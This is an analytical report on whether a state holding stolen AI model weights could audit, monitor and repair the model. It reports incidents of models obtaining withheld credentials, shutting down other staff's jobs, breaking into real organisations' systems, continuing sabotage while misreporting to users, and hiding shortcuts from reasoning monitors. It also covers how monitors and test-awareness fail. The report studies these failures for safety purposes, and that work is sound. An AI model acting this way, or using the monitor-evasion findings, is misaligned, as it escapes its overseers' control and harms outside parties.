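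The auditor first collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour. It then trains the model on them, typically for 100 steps, but lets only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable numbers change. A judge model scores how strongly the behaviour now appears in answers to new questions. The auditor divides that score by the score the model reaches when all the adjustable numbers can change:

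R = (score after restricted training) / (score after unrestricted training)

A value near 1 means that the restricted training brought out almost as much of the behaviour as the full training did. The auditor can interpret the value only by comparison, so they repeat the procedure with other behaviours, or with other models that don't seem to have this behaviour.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that they had trained to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of text attack failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but restricted retraining succeeded, usually most clearly when 3 to 10% of the numbers could change. The retraining examples didn't mention reviews. Similarly, a thief who suspected the accounting model of producing false reports might be able to confirm it without knowing that deadlines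 mattered.

The thief would still have to suspect a behaviour to test for it, but wouldn't need an exact description. On seven of the AuditBench models, the method worked with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. A model trained to oppose AI regulation, for instance, was exposed by examples that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the method may do worse on subtler cases. It also did poorly on laziness (doing only part of a task) when the researchers compared the five models with each other instead of with clean copies. None of the five learned to be lazy easily, including the one that was already lazy.

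The thief could draw up a good list of suspected behaviours from the developer's own publications. The system card for Mythos Preview defines several dozen behaviours that Anthropic measured and describes many faults in earlier versions, such as inventing input data and searching for passwords. The thief could write examples of each and test the stolen model for them. However, Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and their largest model had 35 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a frontier model.

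### What outsiders have found in real models

Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones. Researchers choose a behaviour they can describe in a sentence and train the model until it shows that behaviour clearly. A natural fault may be weaker, harder to put into words, or mixed up with something useful. But natural faults are often easier to notice, because developers don't normally train a model to hide them.

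Open-weight models provide better evidence because outsiders who study them, much like a thief, have the weights but not the maker's internal test results. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, tends to express what looks like emotional distress after several exchanges with a user. Two other open models of similar size didn't. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, using an automated search that repeatedly varies and selects prompts. The search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs.

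Kane and colleagues then tested whether restricted retraining gave the same answers. With 5% of the adjustable numbers free to change, Qwen's ratio was 0.64 for claiming to have run code, and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending drugs. The method also distinguished Gemma from the two models that don't show distress. So a technique developed on planted behaviours has worked on at least two natural ones, although other researchers had already found both, and Kane and colleagues knew what to look for.

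These studies show that outsiders can find real faults without the maker's help, but they do not measure what share of all the faults outsiders find. To work that out, someone would have to compare the outsiders' findings with Google's or Alibaba's internal records.

Closed models offer a partial comparison, because their developers sometimes report behaviour that outside testers found and they had not. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, put an early version of Mythos Preview in charge of vending machines, in competition with older Claude models. The model was told to maximise profit. It made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older models did anything similar. Anthropic called this assessment valuable because its own testing in such competitive settings was still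 limited.

Another outside group gave Mythos Preview the record of a task in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research. An early version actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, it often told the user something different from its private reasoning. Anthropic said it was disappointed by how easily such a record could get the model to misbehave.

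Both groups added to the profile by thinking of situations that the developer had tested little or not at all, and a thief's staff could do the same. But if a state relied on its own testers, its profile would probably be good on the situations they knew and patchy elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models increasingly recognise tests, and this doesn't always show in what they write. To detect such cases in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal signals into short plain-language descriptions. In one scenario, a user of a banking assistant hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model expressed concern and gave the number of a crisis line. Its written reasoning treated the user as a real person, but the descriptions of its internal signals referred to the conversation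 as a safety test.

The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the audit conversations. This figure depends heavily on what one counts, since only 7.6% of the model's turns showed clear awareness of a test, but most whole sessions showed some, perhaps because investigators sometimes discuss the test openly towards the end. In 465 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, the tool flagged seven of about 2,700 turns.

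Anthropic saw no obvious difference in scores between the scenarios that most often made the model suspect a test and the others. It also took an earlier version of the model, suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, and repeated the audit. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse, but it stayed below Opus 4.6's normal level. Deception increased only slightly. The audit therefore made Mythos Preview look better than it was, but apparently not by much.

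The problem may be greater in later models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the company reported that awareness of a test affected a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which includes cases where the awareness may have changed nothing. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If Anthropic doesn't know this either, a thief would not have to recover it, but both would have to allow for the unknown effect when interpreting their results.

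Unlike an ordinary customer, a thief with the weights could run the same checks. Researchers have published a similar tool for describing internal signals, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it on their Llama models. But the thief would have to train a version for the stolen model, and would also need records of real work for comparison.

Building tests from real tasks would help only up to a point, because a model may still be able to distinguish the tests from real use. Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to distinguish transcripts of real use from transcripts of the same tasks rerun with test software, and it was right 78% of the time.

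A stolen model might also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview voiced suspicion most clearly in the most extreme test scenarios, including one in which the investigator told it that a more powerful AI had stolen it from Anthropic. If a model that really had been stolen worked this out from its instructions or surroundings, it might conclude that the whole situation was staged. Neither the developer's tests nor the thief's would then be a reliable guide to what it did next.

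## Rare failures that testing misses

Some faults are so rare that a tester can run thousands of sessions without seeing one. The developer may find one only after its staff have used the model for weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The 24-hour test

Anthropic had let its staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company worried it could damage internal systems, so it kept the first usable version out of its coding tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small group of testers.

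The dozen or so tests included a large automated audit, which the team repeated while suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, but it refused. The team also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents to see how the new model would respond. The team found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own, although it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had not. Research leaders approved it for internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

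Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down every similar job that other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In several cases, the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had withheld. In a few, it broke a rule and tried to hide that it had. For example, it got the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

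Anthropic gave three reasons why the 24-hour test missed the most concerning behaviour. First, an automated investigator struggles to simulate very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that testers would have needed a great many such sessions to see it. Second, the small group of testers could not give the model work as varied as the whole staff later did. Third, with only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

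A state that stole a model could spend longer testing it, because it would not face the deadlines that some outside testers do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that these testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. But the state would still have to simulate long sessions, and a secret project would probably have few testers.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a deliberate test of the same weakness. The company trained a model to start putting bugs into code only after the model had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's audit missed the fault, although its audits had caught the planted faults in all earlier exercises. The monitors it runs on real work detected the bad behaviour when it occurred.

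### How many trials it takes

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs to run about 3/p tasks, where p is the chance of failure on each task. The hypothetical accounting model makes a false report in one of every 4,000 tasks on average, so a tester would need about 12,000 tasks to catch one. After the developer's fix lowers the rate to one in 50,000, the tester would need about 150,000.

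Anthropic reports most of its rates for Mythos Preview as a share of completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent produces many in one long task. The last column below uses 2,300 trials because Anthropic's full audit had about 2,300 sessions.

| Behaviour in internal use | Reported rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
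| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | At least 30,000 | About 20% at most |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | At least 1.5 million | About 0.5% at most |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million coding transcripts | At least 3 million | About 0.2% at most |

This makes the audit look weaker than it is, because one session can contain dozens of conversations. If each session held 50 completions, the audit would cover 115,000. An audit of that size would almost certainly reveal attempts to get around restrictions, and would have up to about a 20% chance of revealing clear dishonesty.

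Auditors also choose scenarios that make a fault more likely. A scenario that raised the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would cut the trials needed from 30,000 to 300. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A tester who knew this could easily create those conditions.

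In other ways, the arithmetic is too optimistic. Trials are not independent, because a fault may occur only in certain situations, and a million completions from other situations would not reveal it. Somebody also has to notice the fault, so if a monitor catches only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials. Even then, a tester can seldom tell from a single example when or why the model fails.

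*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer trials. It estimates how likely each test request is to produce a given bad behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so a tester can forecast what will happen with up to about a thousand times as many requests. From 2,300 requests, a thief might forecast the results of 2.3 million. But it would have to name the behaviour in advance and use test requests that resemble the ones the model later received.

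*PosteriorBench* (2026) covers the related problem of producing many realistic examples of a rare behaviour with little computation. In its tests, no training method from earlier research did better than a simple baseline, which is to run the model until it happens to produce some genuine examples and then train a copy on them. A tester who used that baseline would first have to do the long search that they wanted to avoid.

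### What training records add

A developer's training logs contain far more trials than its audits. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand episodes from Mythos Preview's training, it found the model trying to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeding in about 0.01%. The model used the internet access to download data that gave it a shortcut on its task. At those rates, 300,000 episodes would produce about 150 attempts and 30 successes, while 2,300 episodes would produce about one attempt and probably no success.

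Even with the logs, Anthropic was unprepared for what happened in internal use. It had noticed the shortcuts and was somewhat worried about them, but could not tell how they would carry over to real work. The logs became much more informative once staff had seen the model do similar things outside training.

Training records also show what the developer did to the model, including by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error let the software that calculated rewards see the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic traced the error to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and mathematics exercises. It does not know whether the error had much effect on Mythos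 Preview, but anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning has grounds for extra caution.

There seems to be no established way to recover such a history from finished weights, but a thief could test for its consequences. It could compare the model's reasoning with its answers, and also repeat a test in which Anthropic replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording of its reasoning. The thief could learn from such tests roughly how far to trust the written reasoning, but not that an error had occurred or that office work deserved particular suspicion.

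The thief could read about this error because Anthropic published it. But Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report, partly to protect trade secrets, and a developer may have had other accidents that it never disclosed.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned about serious faults from unintended incidents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safeguards against misuse switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

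OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed models reaching the open internet as early as late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company later conceded that it could have responded sooner. OpenAI also found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

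OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, it found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

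The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In June, Anthropic had said there was a "very low" risk of this model acting against its developer's intentions in seriously harmful ways. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from such behaviour to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

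Once Anthropic knew what had happened, it could reproduce the fault easily. It built simulated hacking exercises that had no permitted solution and took place in realistic-looking settings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, a tester with the right scenario would have a 97% chance of seeing the fault within two runs. The investigator model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in real use must be lower, but Anthropic had missed the fault mainly because it had never tried this kind of exercise.

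A thief holding Mythos 5 could now build the same exercise from Anthropic's published account. But a thief that stole the model in June would have had to wait until the end of July for that account or discover the fault itself. The thief would also depend on what Anthropic chose to publish.

Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and was particularly concerned that the model had repeatedly reasoned its way to the conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. It searched training records and compared versions of its models from early, middle and late in training. It found no definitive cause, but identified one decision that probably made the behavior worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises designed to teach a model to respect boundaries, partly because staff found that version more usable. It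 now considers this a mistake. A thief with the released weights would not have the other version for comparison, and could not tell from the weights that it existed.

METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced a fault and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without the training logs, a thief could study only the finished model's behavior.

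### Could a state learn from its own use?

A state could still copy the monitored use that eventually exposed Mythos Preview's faults. How quickly this produced results would depend first on the number of users. Suppose each official gives the model ten tasks a day and each task takes 20 completions. Using the highest rates consistent with Anthropic's figures, a 95% chance of at least one example would take this long:

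| Behaviour | 50 officials | 1,000 officials |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | 3 working days | Less than a day |
| Clear dishonesty | 150 working days | 8 working days |
| Clear cover-ups | 6,000 working days, or about 24 years | 300 working days |

A state with a thousand users could encounter many of the important faults within weeks, but matching the developer's experience would take much longer. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, IT Brief UK reported. A thousand officials who together completed 10,000 tasks each working day would need about eight years to reach 20 million. OpenAI's monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them triggered by staff deliberately testing the system.

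Secrecy would make rare failures harder to find. If few people know about the theft, few can use the model, and officials in one ministry may give it much the same work every day. Anthropic had this problem with its small test group for 24 hours, but a state might have it for years. The state could disguise the model as a domestic product to get more users, but each additional user would increase the risk of exposure. Its own AI engineers might be the best first users, since their work would resemble the long coding tasks in which Anthropic saw many of its incidents.

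Logging would be easier, because a state that runs the model on its own computers can record everything and may face fewer objections from employees or customers than a company would. It would not need many people to read the logs. At Anthropic, AI monitors screen most of the staff's work with agents, and researchers then read around 50 of the most suspicious records a week. A state could use the stolen model or an open-weight one as the monitor, although the readers would need security clearance as well as technical skill. If agencies refused to share their logs, the state might not notice that the same fault had occurred in several of them.

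The monitors can also fail. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitoring systems, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Complete logs would let a state search again after it learned of a new fault, as Anthropic did, but the state might not know when to look. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and a secret programme would learn of other developers' incidents only when they became public.

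Investigating a large incident also takes skilled people. METR and a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying a single week of the agents' activity. They worked with about 1,300 very long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. A state could afford this, but it could not ask METR to help.

Finally, the state would have to accept some accidents, because monitored use reveals a fault only after the model has misbehaved. OpenAI stopped its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. A state might be more willing to carry on, since customers and regulators would have less power over it, and it would collect examples of misbehaviour faster if it did. But it would learn little if officials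 hid accidents for fear of punishment. Accidents could also do more damage in a treasury or a military command than in a software company, and if the model broke into computers abroad, investigators could trace the break-in back to it.

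## Rebuilding the fixes

A state that finds a fault in its stolen model still has to fix it, and developers have four main ways to do so. They can train the model further, add filters that check its inputs and outputs, give it instructions that accompany every task, or limit its access to things like the internet or a payments system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups the company's measures similarly, under separate headings for training, safeguards that work while the model runs, monitoring after launch, and access for trusted customers.

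| Kind of fix | What the thief already has | What it must build | Data and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Everything trained into the model before the theft | Examples or exercises, a way to score answers, and tests | Hundreds to thousands of examples for a light repair, and far more computing for a deep one |
| Filters | None, unless it stole them too | Classifiers and monitors | Labelled good and bad cases, and perhaps a fifth more computing while the model runs |
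| Standing instructions | A model trained to follow them | The text | Test runs only |
| Limits on access and tools | The state's ordinary computer security | Isolated machines, permissions and approval steps | No training data, but engineers' time |

### Instructions and filters

Standing instructions take very little effort to write, and a stolen model should mostly obey them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override instructions from the organisation running it. A treasury could therefore tell a stolen Astra never to report a check as passed without attaching the result, and expect few officials to persuade it to break the rule. But a model can also break a rule when nobody urges it to, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did when it shut down other people's jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. The treasury would have to test each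 instruction in the situations that cause the fault it is meant to prevent.

The thief may also have useful controls that it doesn't know how to operate. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. That ability is in the weights, but the thief would have to discover which signal turns it on.

Filters take more work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Small classifiers read the model's internal signals at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false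 alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a state running its model on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more.

A thief with the weights can read the same internal signals, but it lacks labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. It could have the stolen model write many of them, but it would still need records of ordinary work to set the filter's sensitivity. Suppose officials give the accounting model 10,000 tasks a day and one in 4,000 ends in a false report, which makes two or three false reports a day. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and the staff reading them might soon stop paying attention.

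For this fault, the treasury could instead build a checking program like the developer's, which needs no training data and makes few mistakes. A state could build such programs quickly wherever the facts are on record. It would have more trouble with faults such as flattery or misleading advice, where somebody has to judge the answer.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also work less well on newer models. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The developer has the same problem with its own copy, but can compare the reasoning with other records.

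### Repairing a fault by training

To change the model's tendencies, the thief has to train it, because instructions and filters leave them as they are. Suppose the treasury has retrained its stolen accounting model on treasury paperwork, and the model is again making false reports in one of every 4,000 tasks.

The engineers first have to reproduce the fault. Waiting for it to appear could take about 12,000 tasks, so they look for a scenario that provokes it. If a failing check and a close deadline lead to false reports in 5% of runs, 400 runs should produce about 20 false reports. A repair that cut the rate tenfold would reduce that to about two, a large enough drop to notice.

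The engineers then look for the cause. The developer found it by searching its training exercises, but the treasury can search only its own retraining data. If the fault came from that data, the engineers may find the cause there, and they can also compare the model before and after retraining. If the retraining only weakened the developer's repair, the cause lies in exercises and reward settings that the treasury has never seen.

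Next they need training examples in which the model reports that a check failed. The stolen model can draft these, and accountants can correct them. They also need examples of checks that passed, or the model may learn to report failure every time. Anthropic has many more resources for this kind of work. Its system card for Mythos Preview mentions private datasets, text generated by other models, and paid crowd workers who compare answers and attack the model.

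The training itself can be cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with a trillion weights and 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

An A100 chip doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 170 hours, which would cost about $250 at $1.50 an hour. One chip can't hold the model, so the thief would have to spread the work over many, but the total cost would still be small.

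Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to attempt the tasks. Generating 100,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each and training on them would take around 110,000 chip-hours, or $170,000. The real figure would probably be several times higher, since chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but a state could still afford it.

Deciding what to reward is the harder part, because a grader that gives points for tidy, finished reports would teach the model the fault again. The developer may be able to restart from a version it saved before the bad exercise, but the thief has to train over whatever is already in the finished model.

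After training, the engineers repeat the test with scenarios they kept out of the training data, because the model may have learned to behave well only in the scenarios it was trained on.

Finally, they rerun the behavioural audit and the ability tests to check whether the repair has caused damage elsewhere. For instance, the model might now refuse to finish any report near a deadline. They can compare the repaired model with the unmodified stolen copy, and go back to that copy if the repair fails. But the audit can reveal damage only in the areas it covers, so the quality of the repair depends on the quality of the behavioural profile.

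Some fixes cannot be made to a stolen model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra credits the model's better behaviour to changes that ranged from the mix of text in its first stage of training to the grading in reinforcement learning. A thief could imitate the later changes, but to change the mix of text it would have to train a new model from scratch.

### How little training can change a model

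Experiments give some reason to think a thief could repair certain faults with very little data. OpenAI researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers to some of 44 test questions unrelated to code.

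The researchers then trained this damaged model on correct code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, or roughly 120 to 140 examples, only 0.1% of answers still counted as misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to the data that had caused the damage.

The model repaired with health advice recovered its general behaviour but kept part of the original fault. It was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with correct code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour declined, though some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. A thief that didn't know where a fault came from might try to repair it with the wrong examples, see good scores on a general test and stop too early.

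Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of fault. They already knew what was wrong, could provoke it easily and had caused it themselves with a short course of training. A fault created that way may well be removable with equally brief training, but it's much less clear that 120 examples would remove a habit a model had acquired over months of reinforcement learning.

The same paper describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained never to refuse, which sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. Further training on harmless text written by people made this more likely. A state that removed a stolen model's refusals for its cyber units, then trained it on ordinary office documents, could have a similar problem.

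Later work suggests that outsiders with the weights can reproduce the main result. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models that had become misaligned through narrow training. They found internal features (patterns in a model's signals) connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting single features returned the misaligned models to nearly normal rates of bad behaviour, and adjusting them the other way made normal models misaligned at rates of up to 62%. They also traced the features to stories about villains and domination in an openly available collection of web text. A thief could copy the adjustments but would not have the text that the stolen model had learned from.

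A suppressed fault can also come back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two earlier methods that tried to prevent misalignment by penalising the internal signals associated with it during training, but both failed. With one, the misalignment had returned by the second pass through the data, and with the other, the model came to represent the same trait in different signals. The paper's own method blocks the signals outright and still worked after a second pass, but that is a short test compared with the retraining a state might do over several years.

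A more worrying fault is covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on this fault, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers tried to stop covert actions with deliberative alignment, in which developers teach a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules forbade covert actions and told the model to report problems openly.

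The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A state that stole a model could read the rules in the published paper, but it would still have to build the training exercises and a reliable grader.

How much of the improvement would carry over to real use is uncertain. The models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. When the researchers made the models less aware, covert actions increased. Some serious failures remained after the training, which also did not fully remove hidden goals that the researchers had planted in a model.

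OpenAI's later tests were somewhat closer to real work. The company replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the thirtyfold reduction in the earlier experiment, and the tasks were still simulated. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

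Training has worked better against hijacking. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red. On the company's own test, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. It helps that an automated attacker can produce new training cases continually, and that a grader can usually detect whether an attack succeeded. Deception is harder to train away because a successful deception looks like good behaviour to the grader.

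### When the developer couldn't fix the fault in time

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had ready for release the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

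The second fault was connected with an improvement. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but a persistent agent may also go around a deliberate restriction. Training against the bad behaviour could therefore make the model less useful, and engineers would have to find a balance by repeated trial.

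OpenAI had the training logs, the reward settings, earlier versions for comparison and the staff who had built the model. It still shelved this version rather than repair it, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public record doesn't show how long a repair would have taken, or whether OpenAI thought one was impossible. But a thief should expect that brief training like that used on the damaged GPT-4o won't fix some faults. It would also have fewer options than OpenAI, because it couldn't wait for the next version unless it stole that too.

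### How a fix can hide a fault

A repair that only appears to work can be worse than one that visibly fails. Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A training run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, but the penalty was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

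Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those two shares are of all the shortcuts it took, then every 100 shortcuts before the accident included about 89 open and 11 unmentioned ones, compared with about 35 open and 20 unmentioned ones afterwards. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen a drop of 61%, although the total would have fallen by about 45% and the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have nearly doubled.

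Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and a thief can read and follow that advice. But the same thing can happen when engineers train against any sign of a fault, as it did in the developer's first repair of the accounting model. A treasury that counted only the complaints in the model's reports would have seen the complaints stop, and might have concluded that the books were in order.

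A good behavioural profile protects against this because it measures each fault in several ways and in several situations. If open admissions fall but errors in the accounts don't, something is wrong with the repair. A thief with only one test for each fault can't make this comparison, and a single test can be misleading. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

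The thief would do better to measure results that the model can't change by rewording its answers, such as the files it altered or the payments it made, and to keep some of those measurements out of training. Neither precaution requires the developer's records, but somebody has to insist on both when the first repair seems to have worked.

### Limits on what the model may touch

Limits on access are easier to rebuild because they don't depend on understanding the fault. If a model sometimes searches for passwords, the state's engineers can keep passwords off its machine without knowing why it searches. If it deletes files it shouldn't, they can let it work only on copies. They don't need the developer's training data or reward settings, and many of the tools are ordinary computer security tools that a state already uses to protect secrets.

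Much of the design is public too. OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and sandboxed execution (running the model's code in a sealed-off space) among its precautions for Astra. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

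OpenAI's experience also suggests how long this might take. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited and more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Meeting the full standard took much longer and caused "great cost and delays". *Path to Astra* reports that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting in mid-August, and that OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run only on 28 August.

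A state that only wanted to run its stolen model would have less to do than OpenAI did. Much of OpenAI's delay came from moving a large and varied research programme into a safer environment, while a ministry could start with a few uses on machines never connected to other machines. It could probably put basic limits in place within days or weeks, before finishing its first behavioural audit.

The limits would be less dependable with a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past OpenAI's isolation. A thief with such a model would have to test the barriers against the model itself, with people ready to shut it down.

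Each limit also takes away some of the reason for stealing the model. An agent that can't reach the internet, change a database or send a message without approval is safer, but officials have to do more of the work. And limits don't help much when the fault is in the work the model is supposed to do. An accounting model with no passwords or network access can still report that a failed check passed.

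## Safety staff and methods in Chinese and other state-linked labs

A state that wanted to test and repair a stolen model would need people who had done similar work. China is the best-documented case, because many of its companies and institutes publish their safety work and several organisations track it. No public evidence links these companies or institutes to stolen weights, but they employ the people a Chinese state project would want to borrow.

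### Safety teams inside the companies

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, roughly estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on harm reduction and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). They should have a fair idea, because they helped set up a large AI safety community in China and many students on its courses work at the labs. But they are also raising money for a project to fill the gap.

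If eight companies each had a team of five to ten people, they would employ 40 to 80 people in all. Ten people could do the expert work behind Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in about two weeks. A state could therefore staff one such assessment from this group, but it would be taking those people away from companies that have their own models to test.

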